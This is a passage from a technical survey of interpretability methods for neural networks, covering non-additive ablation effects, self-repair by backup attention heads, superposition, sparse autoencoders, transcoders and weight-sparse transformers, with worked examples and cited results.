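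The choice of output also matters, because a score can't fall below zero. Once one removal has ruined the model's answers, further removals seem to do nothing. For example, removing one head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its average maths score by 81 points and its general scores by 38, so a mask that includes this head gives almost no information about the others. Logit differences have no floor, though later layers can still saturate.

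In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) tested additivity on a much larger scale. They divided an image classifier into 22,720 components, removed a random 5% of them at a time, and fitted one additive effect per component. On new random sets of the same size, the predictions correlated at 0.65 with the actual outputs. Adding up effects measured one at a time gave a correlation of only 0.34.

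Removing one component shows what it contributes to an otherwise intact model, while the fitted value is its average contribution when 5% of the others are also missing. The two can differ greatly if another component can compensate for its removal. An effect map therefore depends on the masks used to estimate it, and a researcher who plans to remove many components at once should measure with masks that remove about as many. The fit used 100,000 masks, more than four times the number of components, so it did not save runs.

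Even a good additive fit becomes less accurate outside the range of masks used to fit it. On a smaller classifier, Shah and colleagues fitted effects using masks that removed 10% of the components. The correlation was 0.74 on new masks that also removed 10%, 0.70 on masks that removed 12.5%, and 0.68 on masks that removed 15%.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence against relying on additivity. Its method fits decision trees to a model's responses to masks and extracts interactions from the trees. When words, sentences or parts of images were masked, its predictions were about 15% to 25% better than the lasso's. The lasso stopped improving with more masks, which suggests that its remaining error was not just sampling noise. Using the interactions, the researchers could remove more attention heads from Llama 3.1 8B than with the lasso while the model could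 still do a question-answering task. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers, so the effects of two heads don't necessarily add even when neither feeds into the other.

Bair and colleagues compared the two approaches on the maths task. Both lowered the score by almost the same amount, theirs with 300 evaluations and *ProxySPEX* with 500. The comparison is not very informative, because they let *ProxySPEX* search only three layers and gave it a tenth of the evaluations its developers had used for a similar search. The results are compatible in any case, because finding a few heads that matter a lot requires only a rough ranking, while deciding how many heads a model can lose at once requires predicting their joint effect.

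### Testing the assumptions

The most direct test of additivity is to predict the results of masks left out of the fit. These masks should change as many components as the researcher plans to change later, and by as much. If the prediction error is no larger than the variation between repeated measurements, an additive map is good enough for those later changes. If the error is larger and fitting on more masks doesn't reduce it, the researcher can add terms for pairs of components and check whether they improve predictions on new masks.

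Erramilli ran this check on Qwen-2.5-7B. The interventions pushed the activations in eight layers along directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts. The output was how likely the model was to begin its reply by refusing compared with complying, on a logarithmic scale. Erramilli fitted the effects using pushes of size 0.5 and 1.0 and tested them at 0.75, with 128 new interventions on 224 new prompts.

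The additive map reached an R² of 0.983, and adding terms for all 28 pairs of layers raised it only to 0.984. With the pair terms, the average error was 0.3% higher (95% interval: 3.6% higher to 5.7% lower). The experiment therefore found no benefit from the pair terms but could not rule out a small one. It covers only interventions between the two sizes used for fitting, and it does not show that the eight directions correspond to the model's own mechanism for refusing. Pair terms made a clear difference in another of Erramilli's experiments, on the name task.

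A short list of components from the lasso is not evidence of sparsity, so sparsity needs separate checks. A researcher can refit the effects with new masks and see whether the same components rank highest. The researcher can also patch a random sample of the components that the lasso left out. If many of them have noticeable effects, the map is not sparse, and the researcher needs more masks or a method that doesn't assume sparsity. Sparsity also depends on the basis, since an effect concentrated in one feature direction may be spread over many heads.

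Random test masks can miss rare combinations of components that interact strongly. Bushnaq and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they divided a model's weights into small parts and wanted to know which parts could be removed together on a given input. Testing every combination would have taken too many runs, so they used random masks and also searched for harmful ones by adjusting each mask step by step to make the model's output differ as much as possible from the original. A similar search could look for the masks on which an additive map predicts worst.

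## Redundant paths and self-repair

An additive effect map fails completely when two components do the same job and either one is enough. Suppose two heads each write "Mary" and the later layers need only one of them. Let p₁ and p₂ be 1 for an intact head and 0 for an ablated one. The output is

$$f=p_1+p_2-p_1p_2$$

which equals 1 unless both heads are gone. Ablating either head alone changes nothing, so one-at-a-time patching gives both an effect of zero. The map then predicts that removing both will also change nothing, when in fact it removes the behaviour.

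The gradient leads to the same wrong answer, because the derivative of f with respect to p₁ is 1 − p₂, which is zero while the second head is intact. If aᵢ is 1 when the researcher ablates head i and 0 otherwise, the output falls by a₁a₂. This product is a pure interaction, and ablating only one head leaves the other factor at zero. Erramilli proves more generally that if two components have no first-order effect of their own, the gradients and the effects of small changes to one component at a time are the same whether or not the two interact.

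Redundancy is one of three simple ways in which two components can combine:

| Combination | Fall without 1 | Fall without 2 | Fall without both | Additive prediction for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are necessary (AND) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Each supplies half (ADDER) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found all three in GPT-2 small's circuit for the name task. The OR combinations usually joined functions in nearby layers, so those layers may be the best place to look first for redundant components.

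Averaging over prompts can also produce the last row's falls of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 if one head is necessary on half the prompts and the other head on the rest. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, recommend grouping prompts by which components the model relies on for them before looking for a circuit. Grouping separates mechanisms that work on different inputs, but it doesn't reveal two that work on the same input.

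*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard philosophical example of this problem to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock would break it. In this case, called overdetermination, removing one rock at a time reveals no cause because the other rock still breaks the bottle. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed. Preemption is easier to detect because a researcher who knows the first cause can remove it and see what takes over, while overdetermination offers no obvious starting point. In 2024, Mueller knew of several cases of preemption in large language models but none of true overdetermination.

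### How far networks have the same problem

Routers also switch to backup paths, but usually because a link has failed. In a neural network, the researcher's ablation causes the switch, so the measurement changes the path being measured.

Redundant links can make tomography fail even when nothing breaks, since an idle backup carries no probes and parallel links that split traffic evenly reveal only the sum of their delays. Computer networks and neural networks therefore differ in degree, and in what the investigator can do about redundancy. After a computer network switches to a backup, a path's delay is still the sum of its links' delays, so an engineer who learns the new route can correct one row of the matrix. An operator who controls the routes can also send probes over the backup. A researcher studying a neural network has no list of which components will take over, and many may do so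 partially, so the researcher has to add new unknowns to the equations.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues discovered this behaviour in the name task. They called the heads that copy the remaining name to the output "name movers". When they ablated the three main ones, other heads, the "backup name movers", made up for much of the loss. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect. Researchers now call all such compensation "self-repair".

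Erramilli measured the interaction by ablating whole groups of heads and replacing their outputs with averages:

| Heads removed | Fall in the logit difference |
| --- | --- |
| Three name movers | 0.463 |
| Eight backups | 0.350 |
| Both groups, if the effects added | 0.813 |
| Both groups, as measured | 1.869 |

The interaction of about 1.06 is larger than the two separate effects combined. Removing the backups has an effect of 0.350 when the name movers are present and 1.406 when they are gone, so an effect map based on the intact model underestimates the backups' importance by a factor of four.

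Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found the same pattern with different prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise caused the repair, the researchers removed the name movers and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

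Not every head labeled "backup" behaves this way. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) used outputs from prompts with three different names instead of averages. Of the four backups that most resemble name movers, three had almost the same effect with or without the name movers, with interactions of at most 0.02. Another backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 without the name movers, and one that had hurt the answer began to help it.

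### Copy suppression

The name task also uses two heads called "negative name movers", which lower the logit of the name that other heads are copying. McDougall and colleagues showed in 2023 that one head in GPT-2 small suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, and called this copy suppression.

A head like this can produce apparent self-repair while following the same rule throughout. Suppose a name mover adds 3 logits to "Mary" and a later head subtracts a third of whatever the name mover wrote, leaving 2. Removing the name mover lowers the total from 2 to 0. Removing the suppressing head instead raises it from 2 to 3. If these effects added, removing both heads would lower the total by 1, but it falls by 2 because the later head has nothing to suppress without the name mover.

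Erramilli found that the largest interaction among the three groups was between the name movers and the negative heads. Averaged over eight sentence patterns, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.304, and removing the negative heads raised it by 2.270. An additive map predicts that removing both groups will raise it by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136. The interaction was therefore 1.830, compared with 1.08 between the name movers and the backups over the same patterns. With zero ablation, the figures were 1.681 and 1.268. The zero-ablation results also imply that removing the three name movers alone raises the logit difference by about 0.12, so a researcher who tested only that group could conclude that the main heads for copying the right name are slightly harmful.

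Erramilli then tested whether the interactions improve predictions for new masks. The baseline let each group's effect depend in any way on how many of its own heads were missing, but not on the other groups. Each term added to this baseline multiplied the fraction of heads missing from one group by the fraction missing from another.

| Terms added to the baseline | Average error in logits | R² |
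| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| Backups × negative heads | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| Name movers × backups | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| Name movers × negative heads | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| All three | 0.236 | 0.907 |

The backups and the name movers interact strongly when both groups are missing, but few of the test masks come close to removing both completely, so the term for the backups improves the predictions only slightly. These predictions cover one sentence pattern and one type of ablation.

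Pair terms don't fully describe the three groups either. When Erramilli removed all three and subtracted every individual and pairwise effect, 0.319 logits of the effect remained with mean ablation and 0.601 with zero ablation.

Interactions also extend beyond the 26 heads of the published circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of those heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit's outputs are replaced.

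### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared self-repair in models of different sizes. They calculated how much the ablated heads had contributed directly to the logit difference, and compared this with the actual fall:

$$\text{fall}=\text{lost contribution}-\text{weaker suppression}-\text{backup response}-\text{rescaling}$$

The last term reflects the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before the model calculates its logits. After ten heads that retrieve the right name were removed from GPT-2 XL, these three terms together restored 0.97 logits, including 0.51 from the backup response and 0.32 from weaker suppression.

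The researchers then removed heads contributing 0.5 logits from each of six Pythia models trained on the same data. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered to 0.05 logits above its starting point, while the largest, with 12 billion, remained 0.38 logits below. One reason is that the small model normally suppresses the right name by about 1.1 logits and the large one by only 0.2, so the large model can gain less by reducing that suppression.

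Interactions still occur in large models. In another test on the 12-billion-parameter model, Gupta and colleagues held selected backup heads at their normal outputs, and the fall grew from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. Covering 90% of the positive backup responses took one head in the 1-billion-parameter model and 34 in the largest model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that so many responses may partly cancel, but they did not test this. A backup response spread over 34 heads would be harder to recover with sparse methods than one concentrated in a single head. The experiments cover only the name task, so self-repair may change differently with model size for other abilities.

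### Adding columns for pairs

The linear equations can represent an interaction if each pair of components has its own column. For two components, the columns are a₁, a₂ and a₁a₂. Changing the first alone, the second alone and then both gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\\x_{12}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

for the two redundant heads. The matrix has rank 3, and the only solution is x₁ = x₂ = 0 and x₁₂ = 1. Masks that always changed both heads or neither would make all three columns identical.

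With 64 components there are 2,016 pairs, which makes 2,080 unknowns. Erramilli tested whether sparse recovery could still find the right terms in an artificial system with four known nonzero terms: two separate effects, one pure interaction and one pair that imitated redundancy. Orthogonal matching pursuit with pair columns needed 64 masks at one intervention size and 72 at a larger one to reach an R² of at least 0.95 on new masks and find at least 99% of the interacting pairs. Testing each pair separately would have taken 2,016 interventions. At the larger size, methods without pair columns stayed below an R² of 0.5 even with 256 masks, because no values of the separate effects can reproduce a product.

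Identifying which pairs interact is easier than measuring their interactions. When Erramilli added noise to the responses, the method still identified the pairs at noise levels four or five times as high as the levels at which its predictions stayed accurate.

A researcher with access to gradients can use less computation by taking Hessian-vector products, which measure how the gradient changes along a chosen direction. In the example of two redundant heads, the first head's gradient is zero but rises as the second head's output falls, which reveals the interaction. In the artificial system, 12 to 24 of these products and one ordinary gradient were enough. That system's response was exactly quadratic, so the curvature at the starting point also described large changes, but in a transformer the curvature can change along the way.

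The artificial test was also favourable because it had very few real interactions, the researcher knew the right components in advance, and there were no interactions between three or more components. If any one of three heads were enough for a task, only removing all three would have an effect, so the terms for single heads and pairs would all be zero.

Including triples of 64 components adds 41,664 columns. If only four terms matter, the usual sparse-recovery estimate, k log(N/k), rises only from about 25 masks to 37. However, Erramilli's test with pairs already needed far more than 25. A bigger obstacle is that the masks must include the right combinations. If each mask changes a random 5% of the components, about one mask in 400 includes a given pair and one in 8,000 includes a given triple. Larger masks include more combinations but push the model further from its normal state.

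Testing every combination is feasible only for small groups. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ran all seven ablations for each of eight triples of features in a model trained on single-cell data. The eleven name movers and backups in GPT-2 small have 2,047 possible combinations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to account for every interaction, and that such a search is impractical for current models.

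### Looking for backups directly

A researcher who already knows the main heads can avoid most of this search. Gong and colleagues remove those heads, then measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining head has grown. They prove that the change in a head's effect equals the sum of its interactions, of every order, with the removed heads. With three name movers and 141 other heads, the method takes two reference runs and two ablations for each of the other heads, or 284 evaluations per set of prompts. The method gives the total of a head's interactions but doesn't show which of the three name movers are involved.

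Some measurement of this kind is unavoidable because, as Gong and colleagues also prove, a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component. In GPT-2 small, their method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact model. The method was much less accurate at ranking heads by how much repair they provided in other mechanisms, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. It also needs a known set of main heads, which a researcher facing true overdetermination would not have.

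Researchers can also reverse the intervention by starting with a run on a prompt that lacks the relevant information and restoring one component's output at a time. In the example of two redundant heads, restoring either one brings the output back to 1, so both show their full effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the most important name mover had an effect of 0.294 when they damaged it and 2.575 when they restored it, which moved it from twelfth place among the heads to first.

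Restoring components has the opposite weakness. If two components are both necessary, restoring only one has no effect. When researchers damaged the nine heads that help GPT-2 small detect the repeated name, all nine ranked in the top 26, but when they restored the heads, only one ranked that high. A researcher therefore needs both tests, and even together the tests can miss a component that matters only in some partly damaged state.

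It may also be possible to train some of the redundancy away. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained existing models further with a penalty on connections between tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters kept 0.44% of these connections, while its prediction loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in the retrained models had up to four times fewer heads and a hundred times fewer connections. But these results apply to the retrained model, and the original may have used different components for the same task.

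### Is self-repair an artefact of ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no component switches on to compensate for a loss. In their account, some components always oppose others, and an ablation only removes what they were opposing. The researchers also object that an ablation changes a component by an arbitrary amount. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the false version. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement pushes it past its normal value for the false one. Doing the same on the false statement exaggerates the signal instead of removing it.

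To avoid this, Ahmad and colleagues moved the activation in steps between its values for the two statements. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect. They then measured how the contributions of 81 later parts changed with the strength of that signal. For 68 of them, the relationship was nearly linear, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between, which is evidence against these parts switching on suddenly. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task showed the same nearly linear relationship, and all seven opposed the signal. The researchers had chosen the 81 parts for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold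 for other parts of these models.

Other results make it unlikely that self-repair is just a reaction to an unnatural disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in a vision model with meaningless changes of the same size and found that compensation depended on what the missing block had computed. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, but this did not reveal the backups. Compensation also occurs when the damaged heads remain active. Gupta and colleagues used deliberately crude rounding to store the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at low precision. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

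Even if Ahmad and colleagues are right about the mechanism, an additive map gives wrong predictions. In the copy-suppression example, the later head always subtracts a third of what the name mover writes, so its effect is 1 logit when the name mover is present and zero when it is absent. Ahmad and colleagues' method can help researchers identify which kind of self-repair a model has. If a backup's contribution changes linearly as the main signal weakens, the backup was probably responding to that signal all along. If the contribution stays flat and then rises sharply, the backup switches on only after enough of the signal is gone.

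## Superposition: when the links themselves are not given

A researcher can account for self-repair by adding columns for pairs of heads, but this assumes that heads are the right units. An engineer can count a network's links, but nobody has a list of a model's features, the properties of the input that the model represents. With superposition, the features' directions also overlap.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as superposed if their directions are not at right angles and each feature's value can still be read from the activations with little error. The angle condition matters because a neuron can respond to two features without any superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both, but rotating the basis separates them completely.

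Whether a neuron seems to mix features also depends on which features the researcher has in mind. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that is active when x + y is positive. It mixes two features if the features are the signs of x and y, but it represents just one if the axes are rotated so that one of them lies along x + y.

### Three features in two dimensions

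A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. Suppose it holds three features, whose directions have length 1 and lie at 120° to one another:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Small networks trained to compress their inputs sometimes learn this arrangement, according to Shi and colleagues.

If the output depends only on the activations' component along the first direction, small pushes along the three directions change the output at rates of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The negative effects come only from the angles between the directions, even though the effect map makes features 2 and 3 seem to counteract feature 1.

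Reading the activations along some other direction would not help. If g is the gradient of the output, the effect of feature i is xᵢ = g·dᵢ. The three directions add up to zero, so

$$x_1+x_2+x_3=g\cdot(d_1+d_2+d_3)=0$$

An effect map of (1, 0, 0) is therefore impossible, and any two of the effects determine the third. Changing one feature at a time gives a matrix of rank 3, which would be enough to identify three link delays. But the activations have only two dimensions, so only two of the effects are independent. Choosing different masks can't add a dimension to the activations, so it can't supply another independent equation as adding a monitor to a network often can. In general, n directions in m dimensions have at most m independent first-order effects.

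Larger changes can separate the features if the model has a nonlinear step. Suppose a later unit outputs d₁·h when this value is positive and zero otherwise. Starting from activations of zero, full-sized pushes along the three directions now change the output by 1, 0 and 0. This lets a model use a superposed feature without constant interference from the others.

The separation fails when overlapping features are active together. If features 1 and 2 both equal 1, the unit outputs 0.5. Removing feature 1 lowers the output by 0.5, and removing feature 2 raises it by 0.5. An additive map predicts that removing both will change nothing, but the output falls by 0.5. The two features interact here even though the unit reads only one direction.

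### Reading features along known directions

A researcher who knows the directions still has to find how active each feature is. In the triangle, adding the same amount to all three features leaves the activations unchanged. Shi and colleagues point out that no method of reading the activations can therefore distinguish three equally active features from no active features.

Sparsity resolves the ambiguity, as it does in the search for a few bad links. Suppose features can't be negative and at least one of the three is inactive. Then there is only one solution, because any other would make all three active or make at least one negative.

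The method of reading features from the activations also matters. A simple method takes the dot product of the activations with each direction and replaces negative results with zero. It is exact when only one feature is active, but if features 1 and 2 are both 1, it returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Searching for the sparsest nonnegative values that reproduce the activations gives the correct answer of 1, 1 and 0.

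Shi and colleagues also give an example in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. If each feature is independently on 5% of the time, reading positive values of h as the first feature and negative values as the second explains about 95% of the variation in each. The best linear formula explains only 50%, however rarely the features occur. A researcher who tests only linear formulas could wrongly conclude that the model represents both features poorly.

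For larger sets of features, the guarantees of compressed sensing apply only if the directions meet conditions such as low overlap. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that researchers poorly understand whether the directions they learn from real models meet these conditions. It also suggests that the usual quick way of reading feature values is too simple to find the solutions the theory covers.

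### Learning the directions

The researcher has to estimate the directions from the model's activations. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a list of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Researchers call the entries in this list latents, since they may not match the model's features. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activations plus a penalty for using many latents or giving them large values. The researcher chooses the number of latents.

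This method cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data, like two links that always lie on the same paths, because reconstruction alone gives no reason to assign them two directions instead of one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a sparse autoencoder should not be understood as revealing the only possible basis.

Even features that sometimes occur apart can end up in the wrong latents. Suppose feature 2 occurs only when feature 1 does, as "the word is *short*" occurs only with "the word starts with S". Two dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly:

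| Latents | Active for feature 1 alone | Active for both features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1; feature 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Feature 1; features 1 and 2 combined | 1 | 1 |

The second dictionary uses fewer latents, so it has a lower penalty, but its latent for feature 1 does not activate when feature 2 is present, an error called absorption. Shi and colleagues describe a case that Chanin and colleagues found in the language model Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words that start with S did not activate on "short", and ablating a separate latent for that word lowered the score of the correct first letter by more than 6 logits relative to other letters. A researcher who ablated only the latent for S words on "short" would have measured no effect.

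### Larger dictionaries do not settle the units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. In the paper, a set of units is canonical if it is unique, contains everything needed, and has no units that can be divided into smaller parts.

Their example is a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one could have nine latents, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with just one. The larger dictionary is sparser but describes the same information in less basic units.

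The researchers compared real dictionaries by moving latents from larger ones into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Some of the added latents improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionaries had missed information. Others repeated information the smaller dictionaries already had, and some of these resembled combinations of several latents from a smaller dictionary.

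They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. It divided a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This suggests the large dictionary's latents were not basic units, although Shi and colleagues note that the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The test included no interventions, so it doesn't show whether the model uses those parts.

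Dictionaries of the same size agree better, but not completely. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in a dictionary of 3,072 had a close match in another trained from a different random start. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that did not reappear in new runs tended to lie in a smaller subspace that did reappear. Shi and colleagues list this finding among several in which a subspace is stable but the individual directions are not.

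A good training score is weak evidence that the latents are right. Makelov and colleagues considered artificial data with only two true features, where a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a better combined score for reconstruction and sparsity than the best dictionary with two. They knew the true number of features, which nobody does for a large language model.

None of this proves that superposed features are impossible to recover. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) presents its negative result as a measure of how far current methods fall short of what is possible in principle.

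### The same computation in two bases

The choice of basis also determines whether effects add. Erramilli tested this with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers and labels the directions that store each variable. Two of the programs detected A followed immediately by B in sequences of A, B and C. Erramilli ran them on all 243 possible five-symbol sequences.

One basis included the detector itself, a variable that records whether the pattern is present, so an additive formula predicted the detector perfectly. The other basis had only the detector's inputs, such as "the previous symbol is A" and "the current symbol is B", and an additive formula explained only about half of the variation. Adding products of pairs of variables made the prediction perfect again, and the fit selected the correct pair.

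The figure of one half is what one would expect. Let a be 1 if the previous symbol is A and b be 1 if the current symbol is B, with both 0 otherwise. The detector's value is ab. If the three symbols are independent and equally likely, the best additive prediction is

$$\frac{a+b}{3}-\frac19$$

This gives about 0.56 when the pattern is present and 0.22 when only one of its two symbols is in place. It explains exactly half of the variation, and more data would not improve it.

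A formula can predict a detector without capturing what the model uses it for, so Erramilli also tested the effect on the program's output. Removing the detector's directions just before the output reduced R² from 1.00 to about −0.05 in one program and −0.51 in the other. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. Writing back the additive version of the detector raised R² only to about 0.55, while the version with pairs restored it to 1.00.

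In one program, the additive version had seemed much better than this, with an R² of 0.93 for the detector's own values. It was mostly right when the pattern was absent, which was the common case, but it missed the rare cases when the pattern was present.

These programs are much simpler than a trained model, and the compiler supplied the correct labels. The edit also came at the last step before the output, so the experiment does not show whether a rebuilt detector would still work after passing through further layers. But it shows that an interaction can appear or disappear when only the description of the model changes, so the interactions between groups of heads in the name task might look different in a basis of features. Link delays have no equivalent, because the delay of a path is still a sum if an engineer divides one link into two or treats two as one.

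The opposite risk is treating every interaction between neurons as part of a learned mechanism. Bleher tested groups of neurons together in small networks that sort points into four quadrants. Trained networks had many more joint dependencies than hand-built networks for the same task, but untrained networks with random weights had about as many as the trained ones.

### Building a substitute with additive links

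Another approach replaces parts of the model with a substitute that has simpler connections. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what an MLP block does to its input instead of rebuilding the input itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version whose features can write to all later layers. For a given prompt, they also held the model's attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed. The input to each feature t is then a sum:

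$$\text{input}_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where aₛ is the activity of an earlier feature s and the weight w describes the connection between them. The researchers drew these contributions as an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the model's answer. In one example, the model completes an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters.

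The effects in the graph add because the researchers built the substitute that way. It is much less certain that the original model works the same way. With 10 million features, the substitute for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because the researchers left out prompts on which the original model was very confident.

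The graphs are built from a corrected version of the substitute, which adds back whatever the substitute failed to reproduce. These corrections appear as "error nodes", which affect later features but are themselves unexplained, like traffic that enters a network from a point missing from the map. Because the corrections always make the substitute's output on the prompt match the original model's exactly, that match is not evidence that the graph is right.

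The error nodes can account for much of the result. On average, 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output travelled along paths without an error node, compared with 37% for transcoders that write only to their own layer. On a more lenient measure that gives credit for partly explained paths, the scores were 0.80 and 0.78. In a graph of a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

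Because attention is held fixed, the graph also cannot explain why the model attends where it does. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the answer "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part of the computation.

The features also depend on the size of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They often grouped related features by hand to make the graphs readable. Letting each feature write to several layers also simplifies the graphs, but it can merge steps that the model carries out separately. In one case, it reduced a chain of seven similar features to features in the first layer.

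Interventions on the original model partially supported the graphs. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. The same change to the original model and the substitute had similar effects one layer later, but the effects diverged increasingly in later layers. A graph is therefore more reliable as a source of hypotheses about nearby steps than as a complete map from input to output.

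### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues divided the weights of a four-layer language model into parts that each read from one direction and write to another. The parts must add up to the original weights, and only a few should matter for any given input. A part can span several attention heads, so the method does not have to treat each head as a unit.

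Shi and colleagues report that the number of parts in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 when the number of available parts varied by a factor of eight. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew with the size of the dictionary. It is encouraging that the number of parts depended less on the researchers' choices, but different runs could still have found different parts.

The parts also do not meet the goal of letting a researcher remove any combination of unimportant ones without changing the output. After 320 steps, the search for harmful masks still found combinations that changed the output drastically. The model had about 67 million parameters, and Shi and colleagues cite no demonstration on a much larger one.

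### Training a model with fewer connections

Researchers can train a model whose ordinary units are easier to interpret, instead of looking for a better basis in a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many units.

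They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other unit's output fixed at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

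One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 units and 9 connections and works in two steps:

1. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

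Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the circuit than its small size, because the researchers had not used these mistakes to find it.

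However, these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues consider the method infeasible for fully interpreting the most capable models. Some superposition also remains, especially in circuits for harder tasks, where units often have several roles.

To study an existing model, the researchers trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the existing model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the tests covered single features rather than whole circuits.

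Sparse training makes a model easier to map, much as a data centre's layout helps its operator. But a researcher explaining a model someone else has trained cannot choose its design.

### Predicting with a basis that is not unique

A basis can be useful for prediction even if it isn't the only correct one. In the triangle, measuring the effects of small pushes along d₁ and d₂ is enough to predict the effect of a small push in any direction in the plane. For example, d₃ is −(d₁ + d₂), so if pushes along d₁ and d₂ have effects of 1 and −0.5, the same push along d₃ should have an effect of −0.5. Two researchers could choose different pairs of directions and still agree on every prediction. Engineers predict the totals of unmeasured paths in the same way.

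Leask and colleagues therefore recommend trying sparse autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Erramilli treats the basis as a hypothesis and says the researcher should consider other units if errors on new interventions remain large even with pair terms. This procedure can reject a poor basis, but two bases that predict equally well may describe the mechanism differently.

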